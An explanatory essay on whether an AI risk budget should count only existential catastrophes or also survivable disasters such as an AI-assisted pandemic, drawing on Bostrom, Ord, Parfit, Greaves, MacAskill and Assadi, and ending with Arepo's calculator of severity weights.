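# Should an AI risk budget count only existential failures, or also large catastrophes that humanity survives?

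## Which disasters a risk budget could count

A risk budget for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the highest total probability of specified failures that a developer, a state or a society will accept over a stated period. Other dangerous industries have used such limits for decades. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,155 years of non-stop flying by a single plane. The agency defines such an accident as a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing". This definition matters as much as the rate, because the same rate would allow many more crashes if the agency counted only those that nobody survives.

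Which failures an AI risk budget should count is still an open question. One view is that it should count only existential catastrophes, which end humanity early or permanently destroy most of the value its future could have had. Another is that it should also count disasters that kill millions of people but leave the rest to rebuild. People who agree on every probability can still draw up very different budgets if they disagree about which disasters to count.

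Published proposals differ in which disasters they count. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests capping the existential risk that each leading AI company may incur, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk. The economist Li Gan models a similar cap in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), but counts only an irreversible loss of human control over AI as a catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) bases its headline figure on extinction alone: a benevolent planner would accept a one-off extinction risk at the moment of an AI takeover only if it were below 0.28%. A pandemic that AI helped to cause and that killed half a billion people would not count toward any of these limits.

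Campos and colleagues include a wider range of disasters. They would prefer to express risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time, such as a maximum chance per year of a given dollar amount of damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would describe a scenario and limit its probability. For example, they suggest a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, a harm far short of human extinction. They want regulators to set the tolerance democratically, and they noted in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly stated one, even if company policies contained thresholds.

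A ceiling also needs a time period, because small risks add up. Gan calculates that a steady risk of 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year. Risks also add up across companies, and the AI Futures Project's cap applies to each company separately. The philosopher Toby Ord calls for a "strict risk budget over our entire future" in *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage reproduced in the forum post *What is existential security*. He explains that a constant rate is not good enough, because at 1% per century humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about a twentieth of the time it has already existed. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would stay above 90%.

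People usually compare disasters of different sizes by expected value, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by what is at stake in it, added up over all possible outcomes. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives a simple example in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). More than eight billion people are alive, so cutting the probability that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure is an average over two possible outcomes, one in which everyone dies and one in which the extinction does not happen. It covers only people living today. Counting future generations as well makes the figure for extinction far larger, but may hardly change the figure for a disaster from which humanity recovers.

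### What makes a catastrophe existential

In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), titled after a phrase by the AI researcher Samuel Marks, Sebastian Benthall asks which outcomes could possibly be similarly bad. This is a fair complaint about public debate, but the academic literature does have an answer, though it doesn't draw a precise boundary.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the concept of existential risk in *Existential risks* (2002), describing such risks as global and terminal. A terminal outcome did not have to be fatal. His examples for one person were death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence, and his examples for a people were annihilation and permanent enslavement. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) gives the definition that most writers now use. An existential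 risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by their relation to technological maturity, a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest level feasible. Humanity might go extinct before reaching maturity, or survive but never reach it, which he calls permanent stagnation. It might also reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it in good order and ruin its prospects afterwards. He points out that the descriptions of extinction and stagnation are purely factual, but calling a mature civilisation flawed requires a judgement about what is valuable. Any budget that counts only existential failures therefore depends partly on ethical judgements.

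Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divides it into three outcomes, which are a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is intact but permanently stuck in a terrible form. He deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes him as including cases where some minor kinds of flourishing continue, or where a remote chance of recovery remains, as long as "the greater part of our potential is gone". The philosopher Hilary Greaves puts a number on a similar threshold in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), suggesting a loss of 90% and adding that 50% would also be reasonable. A disaster that permanently destroyed 70% of humanity's prospects would meet the lower threshold but not the higher one.

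Under both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, a catastrophe can be existential even if nobody dies. Suppose a government uses AI to watch and control everyone on Earth, and no later generation can remove it. The population might stay at eight billion, but if life under that government is bad enough, humanity has lost most of what its future could have held, which both definitions count as existential. An existential catastrophe also need not look like a disaster at the time. Convergence Analysis quotes examples from Ord, including worlds that forever fail to recognise some form of injustice and worlds in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines incapable of feeling. Ord dates a slow catastrophe to the point of no return, so a budget for a fixed period should include a takeover that becomes irreversible within that period, even if the worst of it comes a century later.

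The same definitions exclude disasters of almost any size if the survivors recover. Ord sets aside "new dark ages" as terrible but outside his subject. He writes that a nuclear war with North Korea, which has less than 1% as many warheads as Russia or the United States, would be a terrible disaster but pose little threat to humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom does list unrecovered collapse as a kind of permanent stagnation. But he thinks one might expect people to rebuild even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain why recovery would fail. An existential-only list would therefore exclude a war that killed seven of the world's eight billion people, if the descendants of the last billion recovered. Recovery here means a return to present technology and institutions, with prospects about as good as before the disaster. A world that had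 only got its factories running again might not qualify.

People can easily confuse the chance of a disaster with the chance that humanity never recovers from it. Ord estimates that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had a 10 to 50% chance of escalating to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. He warns that people tend to treat such a figure as the chance of the end of humanity, without first multiplying it by the chance that the war would end humanity or its civilisation, "which is far from certain".

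A sub-existential catastrophe is a disaster on the scale of millions of deaths or more that leaves most of humanity's long-run prospects intact. The more common term in the literature, "global catastrophic risk", is broader because it covers any risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, including existential risks. Convergence Analysis complains that writers sometimes use "existential" and "global catastrophic" interchangeably. Doing so in a risk budget would obscure the disagreement, which is about disasters that are catastrophic but not existential.

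### Four cases and an example budget

Four cases make the definitions easier to apply:

- (a) an AI takeover that permanently disempowers humanity;
- (b) an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 500 million people;
- (c) a failed AI takeover that wrecks infrastructure in several countries;
- (d) an AI-enabled world dictatorship of unknown duration.

Case (a) is existential on almost any reading, whether or not the AI kills anyone. Greaves notes, however, that from an impartial point of view a takeover would not have to be an existential catastrophe if the AI systems were intelligent and capable of feeling, and large numbers of them went on to live good lives. The same could be true of unfeeling machines if they created many other beings whose lives went well. These possibilities are philosophically serious, but people who want a cap on takeover risk do not have them in mind, and case (a) assumes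 that nothing of the sort makes up for the loss.

Case (b) would kill about 6% of the people now alive, an enormous loss, and leave more than seven and a half billion survivors. It is sub-existential as long as they recover, a factual assumption that may deserve checking.

Case (c) is also a sub-existential catastrophe, if it is large enough to count as one. According to the forum reference entry *Existential catastrophe*, a collapse of civilisation is existential only if it is both global and irreversible, and damage to several countries is not global. Whether the deaths would reach the millions depends on how long power, water and food supplies stay down, so we cannot judge how bad case (c) is from its description alone.

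Case (d) is the disputed one. The dictatorship is existential if it lasts forever and most people under it live badly, but not if it falls after forty years and humanity recovers, however many people it has killed. Greaves points out that people living just after such a takeover could not be certain which kind it was. In one of her examples, AI has made a regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and the resistance still reasonably hopes to win.

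The difficulty is milder for someone drawing up a budget beforehand, because a budget already deals in probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a world dictatorship has a 2% chance of arising and, once in place, a 30% chance of being permanent. An assessor could then enter 0.6% as existential risk and the other 1.4% as the risk of a dictatorship that ends. The chance of permanence would be very hard to estimate, and one careful assessor might put it at 5% and another at 80%. A rival approach, which Greaves leans towards, defines an existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value, so an assessor using it can classify the takeover before anyone knows how long it will last.

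An example budget, with invented figures, leaves out case (d) and uses the two cases that are easiest to classify. Over the next ten years, it allows a 1% chance of case (a), the permanent takeover, and a 5% chance of case (b), the pandemic. Existential-only counting gives lesser disasters zero weight, so the total is 1%. The total would stay at 1% if new safeguards cut the chance of the pandemic to 0.1%, or if careless releases raised it to 20%.

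The two entries add up to about 6%, but that sum gives a pandemic from which humanity recovers the same weight as the permanent loss of humanity's future, and hardly anyone believes they are equally bad. The pandemic entry amounts to 25 million expected deaths, which existential-only counting leaves out.

A risk budget could give the 5% chance of a pandemic no weight, a little weight, or more weight than the 1% chance of a takeover. The pandemic in this example is five times as likely, so it counts for more if it is more than a fifth as bad as the takeover.

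## The case for counting only existential failures

In the example budget, a pandemic that kills 500 million people counts for nothing, however likely it becomes. This follows from a serious argument about how much of what matters lies in the future, though it looks absurd at first. The argument's best-known starting point is a passage in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), reprinted in Philosophy Now's *What's The Worst That Could Happen*. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asks which of the two differences is greater. Most people, he writes, believe it is the difference between peace and the 99% war. He believes the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone is "very much greater".

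Parfit's answer depends on what the survivors' descendants might achieve over the next million or billion years, on Earth and elsewhere in the galaxy. The number of deaths cannot explain it, because with eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and killing everyone adds only another 80 million. His comparison therefore assumes that the survivors rebuild. If they struggled on for a few centuries and then died out, the 99% war would be almost as bad as the war that killed everyone, and the majority would be right that the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war.

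### Astronomical waste

Parfit did not need exact figures for the size of the future, but Bostrom (2003) estimated some in *Astronomical Waste*. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and that an advanced civilisation could support 10<sup>10</sup> people around an average star, or 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. A century has about three billion seconds, so if each person lives for roughly a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion possible lives. If minds can also run on computers, the loss rises to about 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second. Bostrom says that the exact numbers do not matter, only that they are huge.

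Bostrom argues that this makes reducing existential risk more important than developing technology faster. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. Such a delay would therefore lose only a tiny fraction of the future that an existential catastrophe would eliminate. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Reducing existential risk should therefore be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being.

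*Astronomical Waste* compares safety with speed and does not discuss disasters from which people recover. Its argument extends to them easily, because over billions of years a disaster followed by a full recovery amounts to a delay. If the pandemic in case (b) set civilisation back by a thousand years, which is a very gloomy assumption, the delay would be about as bad at Bostrom's exchange rate as adding one ten-thousandth of a percentage point to existential risk. The half a billion deaths would add very little, since by his lowest estimate a delay of one twenty-thousandth of a second loses as many lives. A budget that counts only existential failures rounds these amounts down to zero.

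Bostrom thinks some non-utilitarians should also accept his argument, because it works for any view on which a significant part of what is good adds up across people, even with some discounting of future benefits. He acknowledges that it is weaker for someone who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway, since that person has no reason to mourn lives that never begin. If nobody alive when he wrote would survive to enjoy the distant future, the loss from extinction on this view would be about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people then alive. Bostrom says that avoiding extinction would then be very important, but would not completely dominate other concerns.

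The argument holds even if humanity never settles beyond Earth. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time lived here for another billion years, there would be about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a century each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. He also recommends a rule called Maxipok, which says that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

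### The premises

Large numbers alone do not justify leaving the pandemic out of a risk budget. The full argument needs three premises:

1. The long-run future holds most of the value at stake.
2. Humanity recovers from anything less than an existential catastrophe, with its prospects nearly intact.
3. Futures are mostly either very good or nearly worthless, with little in between.

If all of them are true, a sub-existential catastrophe makes almost no difference to most of what is at stake, and a budget doesn't need to count it.

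Nick Beckstead, a philosopher then working on catastrophic risks at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, states versions of premises 1 and 2 in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). He associates the combination with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He accepts premise 1 for the purposes of the post but disputes premise 2.

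He quotes an opposing view from Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that people are adaptable and that enough of them to preserve the species could already survive a nuclear war, an engineered virus or a supervolcano, for example in underground bunkers stocked with food, water and medicine. Muehlhauser added that a hostile superintelligence could seek out the survivors. His argument is a reason to think that most disasters would leave somebody alive, but it does not show that the survivors would regain modern technology and good institutions, which premise 2 also requires.

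The conclusion fails if any premise is false. Suppose premise 1 is false and only the people now alive matter. The pandemic kills about a sixteenth of them, so it is roughly a sixteenth as bad as extinction. A 5% chance of the pandemic is then about as bad as a 0.3% chance of extinction, which would be substantial in a budget that allows only a 1% chance of takeover.

Suppose that premise 2 is false, and that one in ten such pandemics (an invented figure) would leave a world that never recovered. A 5% chance of the pandemic would then bring a 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe, half as much as the takeover entry. An existential-only budget would count that 0.5%, because a permanent collapse is an existential catastrophe. Beckstead observes that Bostrom's definition leaves open whether an event that kills hundreds of millions is an existential risk. Even with an existential-only budget,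 then, the assessor could no longer ignore the pandemic, because she would have to estimate how often recovery fails.

Premise 3, which is easier to overlook, rules out partial losses of the future's value. Suppose the survivors regain all their technology, but their civilisation is 5% worse than it would have been, for as long as it lasts. Their prospects are "nearly intact", and no ordinary definition would call the loss existential. Yet if the future is astronomically valuable, so is 5% of it, and losing that 5% for certain is as bad, in expected value, as a 5% chance of losing all of it. If futures instead fall into a good cluster and a worthless cluster, a disaster can matter much only by making the worthless cluster more likely, and the budget already counts that as existential risk.

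William MacAskill and Guive Assadi make this point with a formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which someone simply wastes the time or money available. *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Taking the value of a catastrophe as zero, the gain from the action is

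(*P<sub>x</sub>* − *P<sub>b</sub>*)*K<sub>b</sub>* + *P<sub>x</sub>*(*K<sub>x</sub>* − *K<sub>b</sub>*).

The part before the plus sign is what the action achieves by changing the risk of catastrophe, and the part after it is what the action achieves by making a surviving civilisation better or worse.

In their example, terrorists may soon have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also make more authoritarian control practically permanent, leaving the whole future 5% less valuable. If an undamaged future is worth 100 points, removing the extinction risk gains 1 point and making the future worse loses 5, for a net loss of 4. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the world government, because the rule counts only the 1 point gained.

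### Why futures might be all or nothing

Bostrom gives a reason to expect cases like the world government to be rare. In a comment that MacAskill and Assadi quote, he says that the concept of existential risk is more useful the more sharply likely futures divide into very good and very bad ones. Extinction divides them sharply, and he suggests that a civilisation that starts out decent enough might usually correct its mistakes and end up close to the best it could be. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. On their reading, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%.

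Another argument for premise 3 starts from the idea that goodness has a fairly low upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future with a hundred billion very happy people at any time, free from war and needless suffering, on an unspoiled Earth. By common-sense standards, no better future would justify giving this one up for a 0.1% chance of the better future and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If a society like that is already close to the limit, most civilisations that survive and avoid terrible mistakes may also get close to that limit.

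Premise 3 could also be true for almost the opposite reason. Perhaps the best uses of matter and energy produce thousands of times more value than nearly all other likely uses. A civilisation that did anything else with its resources would then be worth almost nothing compared with one that put them to the best use. The evidence about human experience is thin. In one survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but a factor of two is far short of thousands. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether such extreme differences exist.

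They find none of these arguments sufficient, partly because different groups might divide up the resources of space and use them very differently. The future could then be 20% or 60% as good as possible, depending on who controlled what. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of their argument, replied that dividing resources finely enough would help premise 3. With vast numbers of independent groups, good and bad choices would average out, so most surviving futures would have a similar total value. Surviving until the division would then matter most. The commenter conceded that this does not work if only a few groups share the resources, which is an important limit because a few states or companies could well control the first attempts to settle space.

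The same commenter suggested that future people might converge because they want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. If they pooled their evidence about ethics, their beliefs should move closer together, and so should the societies they built. This depends on the people in charge having that motive. Someone who wanted to build temples to a particular god, and did not care whether it was right, would have no reason to change their plans.

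Some people argue for counting only existential failures without relying on premise 3. They think the effects of anything short of an existential catastrophe eventually disappear, as those of wars and dictatorships do over thousands of years. MacAskill and Assadi answer that the same reasoning would apply to many existential catastrophes. If only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, the sensible goal is the survival of some civilisation descended from ours, and a civilisation of AI systems that had displaced humanity would meet that goal. The budget could then exclude even case (a), the permanent AI takeover. Anyone who wants a cap on takeover risk therefore has to accept that some outcomes besides extinction can last, and then has to explain why a survivable disaster could never cause one.

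### A rule of thumb or a strict principle

MacAskill and Assadi attack a strict version of Maxipok, under which, in the decisions that matter most to the long-term future, any action that is near the best overall must also be near the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible benefit might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible benefit from reducing existential risk. This version follows from premise 3 if people can change the total probability of catastrophe, and if the differences among good futures are tiny compared with the gap between good futures and worthless ones.

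Bostrom made a weaker claim, that Maxipok is at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", which other considerations can override. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* quotes this remark and argues that it makes no sense to call such a rule false, since nobody expects a rule of thumb to be right every time. The way to judge it is by how often it gives good answers, compared with other rules the same people might have adopted. An example like the world government refutes the strict principle, but shows only that the rule of thumb has an exception.

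The commenter also proposes a weaker version of premise 3, which concerns permanent changes that would predictably move civilisation away from the best outcomes. The commenter suspects that most of these changes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. If so, a permanent 5% loss would be possible but unusual, and someone who watched only for existential catastrophes would catch most of what mattered. The commenter gives no evidence for this estimate, so it is best read as a statement of where the disagreement lies. Whether Maxipok is a good guide or misses a great deal depends on how much lasting damage is drastic rather than moderate.

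The defence also makes a practical point. Even if some actions are better than reducing existential risk, people need a way to find them. *Against Maxipok* proposes that people who care about the long term should work on "grand challenges", in which decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Its examples include the rights of digital beings and the rules for dividing resources in space. But it is hard to tell whether a treaty on space resources would change the value of the future by 0.1% or by a thousandth of that, so this alternative may be no easier to use than Maxipok, even if the criticism of Maxipok is right in theory.

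The rule-of-thumb reading is a convincing defence of Maxipok as advice to individuals. It is a much weaker defence of a risk budget, because a person can make exceptions to a rule of thumb, while a fixed ceiling allows only the exceptions written into it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company can make a change that reduces takeover risk from 1% to 0.9% but raises the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic from 5% to 20%. A thoughtful follower of Maxipok might ask whether the pandemic could do lasting damage, but the change would count as an improvement under a budget that gives the pandemic zero weight.

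### Neglect and agreement

Carl Shulman, who studies long-term risks, offered an argument for concentrating on existential failures that does not need every premise to be exactly right. In the comments on the GiveWell post, he agreed with Beckstead that disasters short of extinction could do permanent harm, and that their total expected harm was often in the same range as that of extinction-level versions of the same events. But he pointed out that the size of a problem does not determine where extra effort would do the most good. He argued that institutions mostly fail to give extinction-level events the priority their long-run importance deserves, and that there was hardly any scientific literature on some of these events, such as nuclear winter (the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause) and the most extreme scenarios of climate change. There might therefore be neglected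 opportunities to reduce the extinction part of a risk specifically.

Beckstead replied the next day by going through the risks individually. He thought the lesser disasters were generally about as neglected as extinction. Loss of control over AI received very limited attention, but so did the use of AI as a weapon or a tool of oppression. Engineered pandemics received little attention, whether or not they were large enough to cause extinction. Almost nobody discussed natural pandemics that kill everyone, which he thought reasonable because they are so improbable. He conceded that geoengineering was somewhat different, because he knew of no discussion of it causing extinction. He also accepted that nuclear winter got limited attention compared with other nuclear issues. But preventing the worst nuclear winter would mainly mean preventing a war between the United States and Russia, and governments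 and philanthropists already worked on that. Shulman's point seemed to him most accurate for shelters that might help humanity recover from a near-extinction, but his own earlier research had found limited scope for more work on them.

Shulman called these good points and agreed that neglect is only one of several factors to multiply together. Beckstead's list seems more persuasive, because it tests the general claim against particular risks. But it dates from 2015, and his judgements about AI may no longer hold. Several AI risk caps proposed since then count only extinction or loss of control, so the people who draw up such caps are hardly neglecting the existential part of the risk.

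Neglect also bears less directly on a risk budget than on a donation. A donor wants to know where the next dollar will do the most good, while a risk budget sets how much total risk is acceptable. A defender of counting only existential failures could still argue from neglect by proposing that health agencies and other regulators handle survivable disasters and the AI budget cover the rest. This would be reasonable if those agencies limited the chance that an AI system helps someone start a pandemic, but otherwise no budget would count that risk.

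The other practical argument is that people can agree to avoid existential catastrophe without agreeing on much else. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* observes that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values, or even which way of making decisions, should become permanent. The commenter worries that abandoning Maxipok would lead towards "pivotal acts", drastic steps by which one group sets the course of the world for everyone else. Rivals who suspected one another of planning such a step would have less reason to cooperate on safety.

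This is a good reason to keep detailed pictures of an ideal society out of a risk budget. It also creates some difficulty for counting only existential failures, which requires judging which civilisations are badly flawed. The three powers might easily agree that extinction is unacceptable and still argue for years about whether a particular world government counted as a catastrophe.

A pandemic that kills 500 million people raises no such difficulty, because governments with very different ideas of a good future all want to prevent it. Beckstead suggests that work on disasters of this size may win broad support more easily than work on extinction, because people generally consider these disasters much more likely. If ease of agreement decides what goes into a budget, the pandemic has a stronger case for inclusion than the dictatorship in case (d).

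## How much of an extinction a lesser catastrophe is worth

People who agree that the pandemic belongs in the budget can still disagree about how much of it the pandemic should use up. A 5% chance of a pandemic and a 1% chance of an AI takeover can count against the same limit only if someone specifies how bad the pandemic is compared with the takeover. Greaves provides most of the tools for this comparison, although she is trying to decide which events should be called "existential catastrophes".

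### Judging a catastrophe before or after the fact

Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe by its actual outcome, as an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value against a baseline in which humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. Extinction therefore destroys 100% of it, and a lesser event destroys a smaller fraction.

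This after-the-fact definition leaves people unsure whether the disaster they are living through is existential. It can also count a trivial act as an existential catastrophe. Suppose you help somebody across the road, and the small delay changes which people meet and which children they have. If one of their descendants founds a permanent world dictatorship a century later, your help was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but fairly harmless, since nobody could have predicted the dictatorship and refusing to help might just as easily have led to the same outcome.

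One could avoid this result by counting only the harm in the event itself, as people do when they count a tsunami's victims. Greaves replies that this would exclude the standard examples of existential catastrophe, because most of what humanity loses in them lies in the centuries afterwards, however many people die at the time.

The alternative is to judge an event by the expected value it destroys. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed this in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) because of a case that Bostrom's definition handles badly. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, but odd to call it one if humanity later escapes and recovers. Judged by expected value, the takeover is an existential catastrophe because it destroys most of what people could reasonably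 expect from the future. An escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", their term for an event that greatly increases expected value.

Greaves turns the idea into a formula. Let *V*<sub>now</sub> be the expected value of the future on present evidence, *V*<sub>C</sub> its expected value if the event C happens, and *V*<sub>X</sub> its expected value if humanity goes painlessly extinct at once. The event is existential if

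(*V*<sub>now</sub> − *V*<sub>C</sub>) / (*V*<sub>now</sub> − *V*<sub>X</sub>) > *α*,

where *α* is a large fraction, such as the 90% or 50% she suggests. If the future is worth 100 points now, 40 if the event happens and 0 after extinction, the event destroys 60% of the expected value.

She argues that definitions based on humanity's "potential" should be equivalent. If potential meant the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would hardly reduce it, because a free and flourishing world would remain possible. To explain why such a dictatorship is a catastrophe, one has to consider how unlikely the good future has become.

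The choice of definition can change a budget. Suppose again that a world dictatorship has a 2% chance of arising and a 30% chance of being permanent if it does, and that it ruins the whole future if it lasts but does no long-run damage if it falls. An assessor who uses the after-the-fact definition enters 0.6%, the chance that the dictatorship both arises and lasts. An assessor who uses the expected-value definition enters zero, because the dictatorship destroys 30% of the future in expectation, which is below a 50% threshold. If the chance of permanence were 60%, the after-the-fact entry would double to 1.2%, but the expected-value entry would rise from zero to 2%.

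### Causing a loss or revealing one

Greaves's case Secret Lock-in raises a further problem. In it, AI has made a regime permanent, but only the regime's inner circle knows. If the public finds out, their estimate of humanity's prospects drops sharply. So if *V*<sub>C</sub> is the value they would expect after learning that C has happened, the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather say that the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and that the discovery only revealed it.

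Her solution is to ask what the event would cause, an operation that philosophers call counterfactual imaging. The assessor starts with the probabilities that people had before the discovery. In every possible world, the public's finding evidence that the dictatorship is permanent does not change whether it can fall. If it can, the evidence is misleading. The discovery therefore destroys no expected value.

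If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic that killed 500 million people, the disaster would be strong evidence that governments and AI companies were bad at controlling the technology. A reasonable observer would become more pessimistic about the future even if the pandemic did no lasting harm. But those institutions' weaknesses existed before the pandemic, so counting them as part of its damage would overstate the harm it did.

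Greaves also considers using objective chances instead of probabilities that depend on someone's evidence. An event would then be existential if it lowered the expected value of the future according to the objective chances, whatever anyone believed. President Kennedy seems to have meant something like an objective chance when he put the odds of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. The problem, Greaves says, is that chances depend on how one describes the world, and a physicist and a political scientist would describe it very differently. She leans towards probabilities based on evidence, which are the only ones an assessor has.

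Greaves adds that the loss should be permanent. In an admittedly unrealistic example, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, who all live in unrelieved torture. They leave no descendants, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of value is as large as that from extinction. Greaves might exclude this case to keep attention on the dangers people actually face. That is sensible for a definition, but a budget that followed it would give no weight to a temporary disaster, however terrible.

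### From a threshold to a severity weight

Greaves acknowledges that the value of *α* is somewhat arbitrary, and she thinks it should be, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. This vagueness does little harm when people only need a word for a class of very bad events, but it is a much bigger problem in a budget that gives existential catastrophes full weight and everything else none.

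If *α* is 50%, a disaster that destroys 51% of the future's expected value counts as much as extinction, while one that destroys 49% counts for nothing. A 10% chance of the 49% loss is an expected loss of 4.9% of the future's value, nearly five times the takeover entry in the example budget, but it would not appear in the total. Two successive disasters that each destroyed 30% of the remaining value would leave 49% of the original, though neither would count as existential. Moving the threshold to 90% or 20% would create the same problem at the new threshold.

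The threshold would be harmless if almost every disaster destroyed either nearly all of the future's expected value or nearly none. But even if futures are mostly either very good or nearly worthless, a disaster could reduce the chance of a good one by any amount. If every possible future were either good or worthless, a disaster that cut the chance of a good one from 80% to 41% would destroy about 49% of the expected value.

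A simple remedy is to keep Greaves's fraction and drop the threshold. The fraction then becomes a severity weight, *w*, which gives the badness of a catastrophe as a share of the badness of extinction. If every good future is equally valuable and all other futures are worth nothing, the formula is

*w* = (*P*(good future without the event) − *P*(good future with it)) / *P*(good future now).

Suppose that humanity has a 50% chance of a good future and that a disaster would reduce that chance to 45%. The disaster's weight relative to extinction is 5 divided by 50, or 0.1, so a 10% chance of this disaster is as bad as a 1% chance of extinction. If a disaster is unlikely, the chance of a good future without it is close to the current chance, so an assessor can use one figure for both.

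The weight is usually between 0 and 1, but an event that improved humanity's prospects would have a negative weight. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, calls these weights "units of extinction" and points out that they could exceed 1. The simple formula cannot produce a weight above 1, because the chance of a good future cannot fall below zero. To weigh a catastrophe that led to a future so full of suffering that extinction would be better, an assessor would have to go back to Greaves's formula and compare values as well as probabilities.

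The severity weight still depends on extinction being extremely bad. Greaves warns that people who care mainly about those who already exist, or who consider suffering much more important than happiness, may not regard extinction as so great a loss. They would need a different benchmark for measuring the severity of a catastrophe.

### Estimating the weight

Arepo, who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, has built two calculators that estimate such weights. The simpler one is a Markov chain, a model in which a civilisation moves between a few states and the chance of each move depends only on its current state. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) defines seven states. The two final states are extinction and an interstellar state, in which humanity has settlements around at least two stars or has become secure in some other way. The interstellar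 state represents the good future.

Arepo calls our state the "current perils". It began in 1945 with the first nuclear weapons, and people in it can destroy their civilisation but have no self-sufficient settlements elsewhere. A disaster could send them back to a preindustrial state or an industrial state without such weapons, or directly into a "future perils" state, in which civilisation has had a serious setback but can still destroy itself. If things go well, they reach a multiplanetary state, with at least two isolated settlements that could each carry on alone. The user enters the chance of each move between states, and the calculator works out the chance of eventually becoming interstellar from each state.

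*Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, a forum post that introduces the calculators, includes an early estimate by Arepo, who says readers should not take it too seriously.

| State | Chance of a good future | Severity weight of moving there now |
|---|---|---|
| Current perils | 0.52 | 0 |
| Preindustrial | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Industrial | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Future perils | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Multiplanetary | 0.78 | −0.50 |

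A fall to a preindustrial state reduces the chance of a good future from 0.52 to 0.23. The loss is 0.29, which is 56% of 0.52, so this collapse is a little more than half as bad as extinction.

Arepo's inputs show where the figures come from. From the current perils, there is a 7% chance that the next move is to extinction, 7% to a preindustrial state, 14% to an industrial state, 21% to future perils, 46% to a multiplanetary state and 5% straight to the interstellar state. Multiplying each of these by the chance of a good future from the new state gives

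0.07 × 0 + 0.07 × 0.23 + 0.14 × 0.27 + 0.21 × 0.28 + 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.52.

The other chances come from similar equations, which the calculator has to solve together because a civilisation can collapse and rebuild several times. Direct extinction from our present state accounts for only 7 of the 48 percentage points of failure. The rest come from civilisations that first collapse or reach other planets and then fail later.

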